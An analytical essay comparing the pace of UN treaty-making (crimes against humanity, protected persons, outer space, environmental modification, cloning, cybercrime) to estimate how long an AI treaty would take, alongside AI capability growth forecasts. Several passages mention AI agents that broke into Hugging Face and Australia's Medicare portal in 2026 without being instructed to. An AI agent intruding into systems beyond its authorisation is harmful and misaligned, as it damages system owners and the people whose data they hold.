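By October 2024, 86 states supported a proposal by Mexico and the Gambia for a conference in 2026. In the United Nations' *As Sixth Committee Continues Debate, Speakers Still Divided on Whether to Codify*, Iran's delegate calls a convention "premature", and Algeria's says the articles need many amendments before they can serve as a basis for talks. Ireland's delegate answers that agreeing to negotiate on the articles would not mean endorsing them. Sponsors of an AI treaty would need to make the same argument, because few governments would accept a first draft on AI as it stood.

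The committee left the decision to the last day of its 2024 session. Russia argued that a working group should produce a text before the Assembly called any conference, and asked for a pause. Delegates spent the afternoon working out a compromise, in which the sponsors accepted new dates and a line about seeking "the broadest possible support". The committee then approved the resolution without a vote. The Star's *Key UN committee adopts resolution paving the way for a first-ever treaty* (2024) reported that Russia had withdrawn its amendments but still dissociated itself from the consensus. The Czech delegate accused Russia of "bad-faith negotiations", and the European Union's representative referred to one delegation's threat to consensus.

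The sponsors had hoped to start negotiations in 2026 but accepted 2028 to get consensus. Under resolution 79/122, which the Assembly adopted in December 2024, a preparatory committee meets in 2026 and 2027, and the conference meets for three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029. In return, the sponsors got a timetable that runs to the end of the negotiations, which they had lacked for five years.

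Russia resumed its objections when the preparatory committee met in January 2026. According to Just Security's *The Crimes Against Humanity Treaty Advances with First Preparatory Committee* (2026), it challenged the election of the chair, Declan Smyth of Ireland, less than five minutes into the opening meeting. Russia, China and Egypt then reopened the question of how many other officers to elect, which governments thought they had settled the previous autumn. The committee did not elect those officers until 27 January, eight days after the session opened. The Eastern European states could not agree on their two candidates, so the committee had to hold a secret ballot, its only vote of the session. Ukraine's candidate received 126 votes, Slovenia's 112 and Russia's 74, nine short of a majority.

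Such posts are worth contesting because the officers will run the committee's next session, from 12 to 15 April 2027, when it will recommend rules of procedure for the conference, including what happens if consensus fails. Russia can delay the treaty as it delayed the resolution if the rules require consensus, but it will have much less leverage if they allow a vote as a last resort. Singapore has already urged states to adopt the substance of the treaty by consensus.

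There was also some agreement at the January session, where most of the 94 states on the speakers' list wanted a treaty. The committee decided, without debate, that campaign groups, universities and companies could apply to attend the conference, although member states may object to applicants. Viet Nam News' *Combating crimes against humanity must comply with UN Charter, int'l law* (2026) reports a Chinese warning that such groups must not become a pretext for interfering in countries' internal affairs. A conference on AI would need the technical knowledge of laboratories and independent researchers, but under a similar rule governments could try to exclude those they distrusted.

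Governments had until 30 April 2026 to propose amendments, and they proposed 64, according to *Will the Crimes Against Humanity Convention Address Disability?* (Lord, McInnes and colleagues, 2026). In January delegates had suggested new crimes such as gender apartheid, forced marriage and starvation. Russia wanted the treaty to affirm the immunity of state officials, while Germany and Liechtenstein seemed reluctant to change the Commission's text at all. The schedule looks tight, with six weeks of conference time for 64 amendments. It was unchanged in October 2026, when more than 80 speakers took part in a Sixth Committee debate on the conference. Wetzel gives 2029 as the planned finish.

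An AI treaty would probably meet more resistance than one on crimes against humanity. Just Security counted only 10 opposing statements among the 127 on crimes against humanity in the Sixth Committee's October 2025 debate. Negotiators can also start from the definition of those crimes in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court. Advanced AI has no agreed definition, and the United States is already opposed.

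### Six treaties compared

The table covers the planned treaty on crimes against humanity and five earlier treaties that the Commission drafted. Times run from the Assembly's request, or from the year the Commission took up the subject if there was no request, and are rounded to the nearest year.

| Subject | Start | Final draft | Adopted | In force | Ratifications needed | Years to adoption | Years to entry into force |
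|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on diplomats and other protected persons | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1977 | 22 | 2 | 5 |
| International Criminal Court | 1992 | 1994 | 1998 | 2002 | 60 | 6 | 10 |
| Crimes against humanity | 2014 | 2019 | 2029 (planned) | – | Undecided | 15 (planned) | – |
| Law of treaties | 1949 | 1966 | 1969 | 1980 | 35 | 20 | 31 |
| Shared watercourses | 1970 | 1994 | 1997 | 2014 | 35 | 26 | 44 |
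| State immunity | 1977 | 1991 | 2004 | Not by August 2025 | 30 | 27 | – |

These projects were delayed at different stages. The watercourses treaty, a framework convention on shared rivers and other fresh water, spent most of its first quarter-century with the Commission. McCaffrey, one of the project's five successive rapporteurs, recalls in *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* that members decided in 1976 to put off defining "international watercourse" and adopted a definition only in 1991. Governments then negotiated the treaty in only five weeks of meetings in 1996 and 1997. The Assembly adopted it by 103 votes to 3. China and Turkey, both upstream of their neighbours on major rivers, voted against it. The treaty took another 17 years to get enough ratifications to enter into force.

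Much of the delay in the treaty on state immunity, which limits lawsuits against one state in another's courts, came after the Commission had finished its work. AALCO (2005), a legal organisation of Asian and African states, notes that the Commission completed 22 articles in 1991 and recommended a conference. The Assembly returned to the subject in 1994, in 1997 and every year from 1999 to 2003 without adopting a treaty. It adopted one without a vote in December 2004. *The United Nations Convention on jurisdictional immunities of states and their property* (2005) counts 27 years of work up to that point.

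Governments have been slow to ratify the state immunity convention, even though it was adopted by consensus. The United Nations treaty list shows that by August 2025, half of the convention's 28 signatories, including China, India, Russia and the United Kingdom, had not ratified it. It had 25 parties, five fewer than it needed to enter into force. By contrast, the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, was put to a vote. The conference adopted it by 120 votes to 7, with China and the United States opposed, and it entered into force four years later. It had 124 parties by late 2024, but China and the United States had not joined. Adopting an AI treaty by vote could therefore save years but still leave out the states that matter most.

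### Why the fast treaties were fast

The convention on protected persons was a response to kidnappings and assassinations of diplomats, which had been happening since the late 1960s. One victim was West Germany's ambassador to Guatemala. Every government faced this danger because even states that disagreed about much else had embassies to protect, and few had anything to lose from a treaty.

The Commission also shortened its usual procedure. According to Wood's *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of Crimes against Internationally Protected Persons*, members set up a working group under Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan instead of waiting for a rapporteur's reports. They could draw on the hijacking treaties and on drafts from Uruguay and the American member. They provisionally adopted 12 articles in a single session and sent them to governments and the Assembly at the same time, without a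 second reading. The Sixth Committee then finished the negotiation during its regular session in autumn 1973.

Governments were quick partly because they preferred familiar wording. The Commission's articles had departed quite a lot from the hijacking treaties, and the Sixth Committee moved the text back towards them. The hardest dispute was over national liberation movements. Negotiators resolved it without changing the treaty's obligations, by adding a paragraph to the resolution that adopted the treaty, which said the convention could not prejudice the right to self-determination. Sponsors of an AI treaty could try putting general statements about peaceful uses or help for developing countries in the resolution too, though governments that wanted a real right to technology would probably insist on an article in the treaty.

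The convention came about quickly, and by May 2008 it had 168 parties, many of which joined after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Wood nevertheless judges that it has been "of more symbolic than practical importance".

The criminal court was created quickly only if the count starts in 1992. The Assembly had first asked the Commission about such a court in 1948, so there was already much earlier thinking to draw on. The wars in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda later created demand for trials, and the Security Council's two special tribunals showed that international trials could work. At the Rome conference, supporters were willing to vote when consensus failed.

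The Commission would have finished its work on the law of treaties sooner if it had settled earlier on the form. Members spent part of the 1950s on a code that would not have been a treaty. According to a United Nations history of the convention, Humphrey Waldock returned the project to drafting a treaty after he became rapporteur in 1961, and the Commission finished its work in 1966. The same history calls the Vienna meetings of 1968 and 1969 the last great codification conference to work successfully by voting.

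An AI referral could follow the same procedure, but the circumstances would be different. The Assembly could specify the form of the text, as the model referral does, and the Commission could use a working group. Governments share a danger, as they did in 1971, but those with leading laboratories also expect military and economic gains from the technology. A disaster might change their priorities, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face and Medicare in the summer of 2026 did not cause enough damage to prompt anyone to sponsor a treaty.

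### A calendar for an AI treaty

If the Assembly asked for a treaty in December 2027, the earlier cases would give the following dates.

| Pace | Final draft | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected persons | Mid-2028 | December 2029 | Early 2033 |
| Model referral, then the protected-persons pace | Mid-2031 | December 2032 | Early 2036 |
| International Criminal Court | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Mid-2037 |
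| Crimes against humanity | 2032 | 2042 | 2045 or later |

For the treaty on protected persons, the Commission finished its work seven months after the request, the Assembly adopted the treaty 24 months after the request, and the treaty entered into force five years and two months after the request. Adding these intervals to December 2027 gives the first row. The second row starts from the model referral's 2031 deadline for a final draft and adds 17 months for negotiation and three years and two months for ratification. The third row adds five years and eight months, and then almost four more years, as with the criminal court.

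If an AI treaty begun in 2027 kept pace with the one on crimes against humanity, the draft articles would take five years, until 2032, and adoption another ten, until 2042. Nobody knows how long the crimes against humanity treaty will take to ratify. The AI treaty would enter into force in 2045 if ratification took three years, as it did for the protected persons convention, or in 2059 if it took 17, as it did for the watercourses convention.

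The first row is close to impossible for AI. The Commission's new members would have to complete the articles in their first summer, with no second reading, on a subject the Commission has never studied. The second row is a more useful best case. It would require the Commission to meet both of the model referral's deadlines and governments to agree on AI as quickly as they once did on protecting their own diplomats. If governments treat AI as they have treated crimes against humanity, the treaty could take at least 18 years from the referral to enter into force.

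### How far AI could move in the meantime

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the full series since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

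Later estimates are longer than 89 days but still short. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires the model to succeed 80% of the time. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives "roughly every four months".

If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/*d*) times as long. The protected-persons convention took 24 months from request to adoption. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would double six times in that period, a 64-fold increase. If a model could handle eight-hour tasks at the time of the request, its successors could handle 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, when the Assembly adopted the treaty. Over the same 24 months, the horizon would grow almost 300-fold with a doubling time of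 89 days, and 13-fold with one of 196 days.

Over the 15 years planned for the crimes against humanity treaty, this calculation would allow 45 doublings, and the eight-hour task would grow into one that takes longer than the age of the universe. Well before then, either the trend will slow or the measure will stop being meaningful. METR (May 2026) already considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The trend is therefore decent evidence about the next two or three years, but almost none about 2042.

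Some forecasters expect much slower change. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. It defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The institute has noted that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

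If the slower forecasts are right, a treaty that takes until 2045 could still arrive before AGI, but the systems that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare were nowhere near the institute's definition of AGI. Slower progress would mainly help the drafters, because their technical assumptions would last longer. With a four-month doubling time, there would be 15 doublings between the referral and adoption even in the calendar's best case, so the Commission would have to write articles that make sense for systems nobody can yet describe. Duties to report incidents and assess risks might still apply to those systems, but a list of dangerous capabilities from 2028 would probably be out of date.

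### Ways to save time

Deadlines work best on the part of the process that the Assembly controls. The worst delay for the crimes against humanity treaty came between 2019 and 2024, after the Commission had finished its draft but before governments agreed to start negotiations. Sponsors of an AI treaty could prevent such a gap by setting a conference date in the original request, for example 2032 "unless the Assembly decides otherwise". The custom of consensus would then favour the treaty, because opponents would need agreement to cancel the conference. Without the gap, a treaty moving at the pace of the crimes against humanity treaty would be adopted in 2037 instead of 2042. But a promise to negotiate would lose votes in 2027, and a deadline cannot make parliaments ratify the treaty.

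States could avoid some of the wait for ratification by applying the treaty provisionally. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Under an AI treaty, states could begin exchanging incident reports as soon as they signed. In the model referral's best case, the exchange might begin in early 2033 instead of early 2036.

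This would be harder for the licensing articles, because licensing needs new legislation in most countries, and a government might be unable to apply those articles until its parliament had passed a law. Unless the treaty says otherwise, a state can also easily end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Russia did so in 2009 with an energy treaty it had been applying provisionally since 1994.

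A low threshold for entry into force may save less time than it seems, because how much governments want a treaty appears to matter more than how many ratifications it needs. The Rome Statute needed 60 ratifications, the most in the table, and got them in under four years. The state immunity convention needs 30 and did not have them after twenty years.

The state immunity convention would have entered into force in June 2018 if it had required 22 ratifications, as the protected persons convention does, and in June 2010 if it had required ten. Its first ten parties would have been Austria, Iran, Japan, Kazakhstan, Lebanon, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. An early start has some value because the parties can set up institutions and begin collecting reports. But an AI treaty ratified only by ten countries without frontier laboratories would have almost nothing to regulate.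 Some treaties avoid this problem by requiring particular states to ratify, which lets each of them hold up entry into force.

Political commitments are the fastest remedy because they need neither ratification nor a finished text. If the Commission had a first draft by 2029, the Assembly could invite governments to follow its article on incident reporting voluntarily while work on the rest continued. Governments would learn which details did not work before the wording became binding. A treaty can also have some effect before it enters into force. The International Court of Justice quoted the watercourses convention four months after its adoption and almost 17 years before it entered into force. But existing law already supported several of that convention's main duties, and it would not support most AI rules.

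A state can drop a political commitment overnight. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The three governments did not sign a partial ban until 1963. A similar pause on the riskiest AI training would be harder to maintain, because states can often detect a nuclear explosion from abroad but might not notice a training run.

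## Technology treaties made through the General Assembly without the Commission

The General Assembly has produced treaties on outer space, environmental warfare and cybercrime without sending any of them to the Commission. It also tried to produce a treaty on human cloning but adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Wilson and Baum noted that the Assembly often opens a treaty for signature directly, and at other times sets up a conference or a subsidiary body to work out the text. Delegates acting on government instructions drafted all of these texts.

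| Subject | Proposed by | Drafting body | First text | Time to adoption | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | United States and Soviet Union, 1957–58 | Outer space committee (28 states) | US and Soviet drafts, 1966 | 8 years from the first committee, 6 months from the drafts | More than 110 |
| The Moon | Argentina, 1970, and Soviet Union, 1971 | Outer space committee | Argentine and Soviet drafts | 9 years | 17 |
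| Environmental modification | Soviet Union, 1974 | Disarmament conference in Geneva (about 30 states) | Soviet draft, 1974, then identical US and Soviet drafts, 1975 | 2 years | Nearly 80 |
| Human cloning | France and Germany, 2001 | Committee and working groups under the Sixth Committee | Rival proposals, with a full draft from Costa Rica in 2003 | 3½ years | None (declaration only) |
| Cybercrime | Russia, 2017 | Ad hoc committee open to all states | Russian draft, then the chair's text | 5 years from the mandate | 3 ratifications, not in force |

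### Outer space

The space negotiations grew out of the arms race, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. According to Koroma (2011), the superpowers were concerned above all with the legal status of space and its potential military uses. In a 1957 memorandum to the Assembly, the United States proposed a multilateral control system as a first step towards keeping space for peaceful and scientific purposes. The Soviet Union proposed its own broad agreement early in 1958, as its delegate later reminded the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space.

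The Assembly created that committee in 1958 as a temporary body of 18 states. A year later it made the committee permanent with 24 members (Jasentuliyana 1995, *Recent Developments in United Nations Activities Relating to Outer Space*), and it later raised the number to 28. The Soviet Union boycotted the temporary committee because Western states and their allies held most of the seats. The permanent committee did little until the two sides agreed on its membership and on making decisions by consensus, which in practice meant that neither superpower could be outvoted. According to *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk 2025), it was the first permanent UN body to formally adopt the consensus rule.

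On 20 December 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that all states were free to explore and use space and that none could appropriate it. It also invited its Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space to study the legal problems of exploring and using space. A year later the General Assembly noted "with regret" that the committee had made no legal recommendations.

The committee's legal subcommittee met for the first time that summer, holding 15 meetings in Geneva under Manfred Lachs, a Polish lawyer (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 1962). One of its main disputes was whether companies could operate in space. The Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private satellites. They settled the dispute in the declaration of legal principles that the Assembly adopted in December 1963, which allows companies to operate in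 space if a government authorises and continually supervises them. The state bears international responsibility for what they do. The Soviet Union also dropped a proposed ban on spy satellites after it had begun flying its own.

The space treaty's clause on companies would be very useful in an AI treaty. Under the general rules of state responsibility, the United States would probably not have been answerable for the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. If the same clause had applied to AI, then on its usual reading the company's conduct would have counted as the state's, and Australia would not have had to prove that American regulation was inadequate. But governments accepted the clause when there were hardly any private space companies. The United States would take on a much larger risk by accepting the same responsibility for its AI industry today.

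In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted full draft space treaties on the same day. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space, and the United States accepted the wider scope. By July the subcommittee was working through both texts in Geneva. The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Summary Record of the Sixty-Second Meeting* (1966) shows the Egyptian delegate linking the work to disarmament and raising the nuclear test ban. The hardest dispute was over a Soviet demand for equal access to tracking stations in other countries. The Soviet Union eventually settled for a clause under which states consider such requests on an equal basis.

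The Assembly approved the Outer Space Treaty on 19 December 1966, six months after receiving the drafts, and it entered into force in October 1967. That is faster than any treaty the Commission has drafted, but only when counted from 1966. Delegates had been debating space since 1958, and much of the treaty repeats the 1963 declaration.

The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon and national claims to territory in space. It does not ban spy satellites, or nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets. Each superpower therefore kept the military systems it relied on and gave up others that neither had deployed.

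Drawing on the archives of several governments, van Eijk argues that the treaty's drafters could agree because they had shut out most of the newly independent countries. Space lawyers, by contrast, often present the treaty as unusually inclusive because everyone agreed to it. The obstacles ranged from the way the UN handled documents to racial segregation in the United States, which affected diplomats who came to meetings there. The committee's 28 members were fewer than a quarter of the 122 states in the UN at the end of 1966.

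A committee of that size might also be the quickest way to draft an AI treaty. But developing countries would have good reason to object, and they now have enough votes in the Assembly to stop it. Sponsors would probably need a committee open to all states, with a smaller group doing much of the bargaining in private.

### The Moon Agreement

The same committee, still working by consensus, later wrote the Moon Agreement, which few states joined. Argentina proposed rules on lunar resources in 1970, and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty on the Moon in 1971. The Assembly adopted the agreement without a vote in December 1979. It calls the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". The parties promise to set up an international system for mining when it is about to become feasible, and to share the benefits fairly.

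The United States, the Soviet Union and China never signed the Moon Agreement, and American space enthusiasts campaigned against it. Saudi Arabia withdrew in January 2024, which left 17 parties. *A New Format for Space Law?* (Hobe, 2020) treats the agreement as the end of the treaty-making phase of space law. The UN's outer space committee has not produced a treaty since.

Nobody could mine the Moon when the Moon Agreement was adopted in 1979, so no government had to give up an existing business. But by joining, states that hoped to mine it would have been promising to share unknown profits on terms to be settled later. A framework convention on AI could run into the same problem. Developing countries would want a promise of shared technology or income, and if the details were left to a later protocol, the states with leading laboratories might refuse to sign because they wouldn't know how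 much they were agreeing to share.

### Environmental modification

Between 1967 and 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. After the operation became public, the US Senate asked the government to negotiate a ban on environmental warfare. The Soviet Union acted first, bringing a draft treaty to the General Assembly in 1974.

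The Assembly sent the draft to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a body of about 30 states in Geneva that the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. The Conference reported to the Assembly but was not part of it. The two governments negotiated privately and submitted identical drafts in August 1975. Other members then had to persuade both superpowers to change a text they had already agreed on.

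The identical drafts were narrower than the original Soviet one. They banned only military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another party. The negotiators recorded their understanding of these words separately from the treaty:

- Widespread effects cover several hundred square kilometres.
- Long-lasting effects continue for months, or about a season.
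- Severe effects involve serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile uses of environmental modification whose effects meet at least one of three criteria: widespread, long-lasting or severe. Mexico and several other countries objected that such a threshold would implicitly permit smaller attacks, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept it. It is debatable whether the US cloud seeding in Southeast Asia would have met the threshold, since nobody could say with confidence how much extra rain had fallen. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, and it entered into force in October 1978.

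Unlike a compute limit, the threshold does not become obsolete as technology improves, because it refers to the purpose and effects of an attack rather than to a particular technique. Drafters could ban hostile uses of AI in much the same way, but a treaty that did only that would leave out accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into foreign systems, it was not part of an attack by the United States, and many advocates of an AI treaty worry at least as much about losing control of a system as about deliberate misuse.

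The convention was also an easy promise to make. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects a violation complains to the Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto. The lack of checks has probably done little damage, because weather is hard to aim as a weapon and its effects are difficult to predict. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has no inspections, and it turned out much worse. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons in breach of it until defectors exposed the programme. AI is much more useful than weather modification, so an AI treaty without checks would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention.

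### Human cloning

France and Germany proposed a treaty against human cloning in August 2001, four years after Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. They wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, in which a doctor implants a cloned embryo so that it develops into a baby. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, so France and Germany expected a quick agreement. They postponed the question of research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain cells.

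The Assembly gave the subject to the Sixth Committee and, that December, set up an ad hoc committee open to all states. States soon disagreed over the treaty's scope. The United States, Costa Rica, Spain and others wanted to ban all human cloning. They argued that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly approve of creating human embryos and destroying them for research. Britain, China and several other countries that allowed such research refused to accept a wider ban. In 2003 Costa Rica submitted a full draft treaty that covered both reproductive and research cloning.

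On 6 November 2003 the Sixth Committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, for an Iranian motion to postpone discussion of human cloning for two years. The full Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides still disagreed in 2004 and accepted an Italian proposal to negotiate a declaration instead of a treaty. The Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters of research cloning could read this as allowing such research, since they did not think it incompatible with either. Of the original sponsors, Germany voted in favour and France against.

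Another vote or two in 2003 would not have saved the treaty, because if the supporters of a total ban had won, the countries doing most of the research could have stayed out. The treaty failed even though nearly everyone agreed on the narrower ban, because some governments preferred no treaty to a partial one.

People who favour AI regulation are similarly divided. Some want to ban training above a certain level, and others would start with testing or incident reports. If governments took up those positions, supporters of a strict ban might reject a modest treaty because it seemed to legitimise everything else companies were doing. States that wanted no treaty at all could encourage them by proposing amendments to widen its scope.

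### Cybercrime

Russia circulated a draft cybercrime treaty at the UN in 2017. In December 2019 it won a resolution setting up an ad hoc committee to write such a treaty, by 79 votes to 60 with 33 abstentions. Opponents included the United States and the European Union, which already had a treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's convention of 2001, and feared that Russia wanted wider powers to police speech online.

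The vote is a useful precedent for an AI mandate. Russia had about 57% of the votes cast for and against, which would not have been enough if the Assembly had required two thirds. A majority of that size can therefore start treaty negotiations even if most Western states vote against them. Russia's draft resolution on AI in November 2026 also received 79 votes in favour.

The opponents stayed in the talks, probably because leaving would have let Russia write the text. In 2021 they helped secure a rule that the committee would need a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions if consensus failed. Russia submitted a new draft that year with a long list of crimes, some connected with extremism. The committee's Algerian chair instead prepared a negotiating text from many countries' proposals. The finished convention defines 11 crimes, such as hacking, online fraud and distributing child sexual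 abuse material, and borrows a good deal from the Council of Europe's treaty.

It also requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of other serious crimes, which human rights groups and technology companies say could help governments pursue their critics. At the last session, in August 2024, Iran demanded votes on removing several human rights safeguards and lost those votes. The committee then approved the text by consensus, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. The sponsor got its treaty but lost control over much of the content, and sponsors of an AI treaty would have to accept the same risk.

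The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025) gave an early count of 65 signatories, while Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* gave 72. The signature dates in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, support the higher figure for the two-day ceremony. By 25 September 2026 the total had reached 95, including the European Union and Palestine. The database shows that 17 of these signed between July and September, including Canada, India, Indonesia, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States is not on the list. In October 2025 the State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, that it was still reviewing the treaty.

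Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified it. The treaty will enter into force 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation, predicted after the ceremony that reaching 40 should not take long given the level of support. Three ratifications in the first eleven months are a slow start, but many parliaments take longer than that to ratify a treaty. For now, the older treaty has far more practical value. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties as of 2 June 2026.

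The first three governments to ratify also made exceptions. All three rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, citing Islamic law and its own legislation and values. Azerbaijan will treat some of the listed acts as crimes only if they cause serious harm. An AI treaty that allowed reservations as freely could have many parties but few common duties, so drafters would have to list the articles that no state may exclude.

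Even if the convention had been in force, it would have helped little with the Medicare breach. The United States has not joined it, and the crime of illegal access requires intent, which may be impossible to prove against anyone when an AI agent breaks into a system without being instructed to.

### Why governments kept the drafting to themselves

The Commission's records from 1962, when the legal work on space began, contain little sign that it had turned space law down. Its page on the *Fourteenth Session (1962)* lists three topics for that year: the law of treaties, its future programme and special missions, which are temporary diplomatic delegations. The Commission also had other work ahead of it. In December 1961, two days before giving the legal problems of space to the outer space committee, the Assembly had recommended that the Commission work on subjects including state responsibility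 and the succession of states.

On 3 May 1962, the International Law Commission discussed which topics to take up next. According to its *Summary record of the 635th meeting* (1962), the American member, Herbert Briggs, recalled his Soviet colleague Grigory Tunkin's view that the Commission could handle at most four topics. Briggs wanted to limit new appointments to state responsibility, the succession of states, possibly special missions, and relations between states and international organisations. Space was not on his list, and although a survey that the Secretary-General prepared for the Commission in 1971 included a chapter on space law, the outer space committee had already produced a treaty by then.

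The Commission could easily have contributed. It was in session in Geneva throughout the three weeks of the space subcommittee's first meetings there, and Lachs, the subcommittee's chair, was also a member of the Commission.

The lack of state practice on space does not explain the choice very well either. The Commission took up state responsibility and the succession of states even though the Austrian member, Alfred Verdross, warned at the meeting on 3 May that both were still developing and lacked the fairly consistent practice that had helped with diplomatic relations.

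A better explanation is that governments considered space too important to leave to independent lawyers. According to a UN General Assembly record, Hungary's delegate told the First Committee in 1962 that space exploration was not a matter for technicians and scientists alone, because decisions made then would shape future relations in space. The superpowers would have been even less willing to let lawyers decide which weapons they could put there. In the outer space committee, they could trade clauses and block anything they disliked. They could not instruct the Commission's members in the same way, and the Commission can adopt articles by majority vote.

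Governments had different reasons for taking each of the other subjects elsewhere. Environmental warfare was a disarmament question, and the superpowers already had a conference for those. Cybercrime went to a committee supported by the UN's crime office in Vienna, whose staff had helped governments negotiate treaties on organised crime and corruption about two decades earlier. Police and prosecutors could take part directly in the committee's negotiations. The sponsors of a cloning treaty thought the substance was already agreed and wanted a treaty quickly, and a long legal study would have delayed them. The Assembly did not use the Commission for cloning even though the Sixth Committee, which handles the Commission's reports, ran the negotiations.

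Most of these reasons also apply to AI. The technology has military value, technical experts would want to take part, and supporters are in a hurry. The United States and China would probably insist on negotiating the main limits themselves. The Elders' request therefore departed from usual practice, which may help explain why no government took it up.

### Which conditions would hold for AI

The two successful arms-related treaties, on outer space and environmental modification, had four conditions in common. Few states had the technology, the leading powers agreed, the banned uses were largely undeveloped, and the prohibitions were narrow. The table compares these cases with advanced AI.

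| Subject | Few capable states | Leading powers agreed | Largely undeveloped use | Narrow limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer space | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the banned uses | Yes |
| The Moon | Yes | On the text, but they did not join | Yes | No |
| Environmental modification | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Human cloning | No | No | Only reproductive cloning | Disputed |
| Cybercrime | No | No | No | Partly |
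| Advanced AI | Yes, for the most capable models | No | No | Depends on the mandate |

The two successes share all four conditions, so comparing them does not reveal which condition mattered most, and the other cases help only a little. The Moon Agreement failed even though few states were capable and the use was undeveloped, so those two conditions are not enough. The Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention even though it met almost none of the conditions, but the convention may take years to enter into force.

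AI looks most like the space race in the number of countries involved. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most capable models, so an agreement between two governments would cover most of that development. But unlike a rocket, a model whose developer has published its parameters can be downloaded and run by anyone with suitable computers. A treaty between the present leaders would therefore need wider membership sooner than the space treaty did. Private companies also matter much more than they did in 1966, and they would lobby against limits with more money than the campaigners who opposed the Moon Agreement had.

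Agreement between the leading powers was probably decisive. In both successes, the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main texts, and the other delegates worked from those. The United States and China have produced no comparable text on AI. The Cold War examples do at least show that rivals can make such treaties while preparing for war with each other, if each side wants the limit to apply to both.

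If the United States and China had an agreed text, they could take it to a committee and perhaps finish within two years, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on environmental modification. They would have little use for the Commission. A Commission draft would be more valuable if they were not yet ready to agree, because the legal work would already be done when they were. Something like this happened with the International Criminal Court, where the Commission had a draft statute ready before most governments had decided what they wanted. A draft on AI, however, could go out of date before governments were ready to use it.

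A treaty's prospects seem to depend less on whether a use already exists than on whether a powerful state wants to keep the option. Reproductive cloning and lunar mining were both undeveloped, but some governments cared about what might come after them. The environmental treaty was easier because hardly anyone wanted the weapon, even though the United States had tried an early version. Powerful states are especially likely to want to keep the option of developing more capable AI, because companies already earn large sums from their models and governments expect military and economic advantages from the next ones.

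Bans on some particular uses of AI might pass, and the best candidate is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, none is known to have handed that decision to AI, and President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of it. The ban would also be narrow enough to write in a page or two. Even so, the United States, Russia and three other nuclear-armed states voted in 2025 against a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

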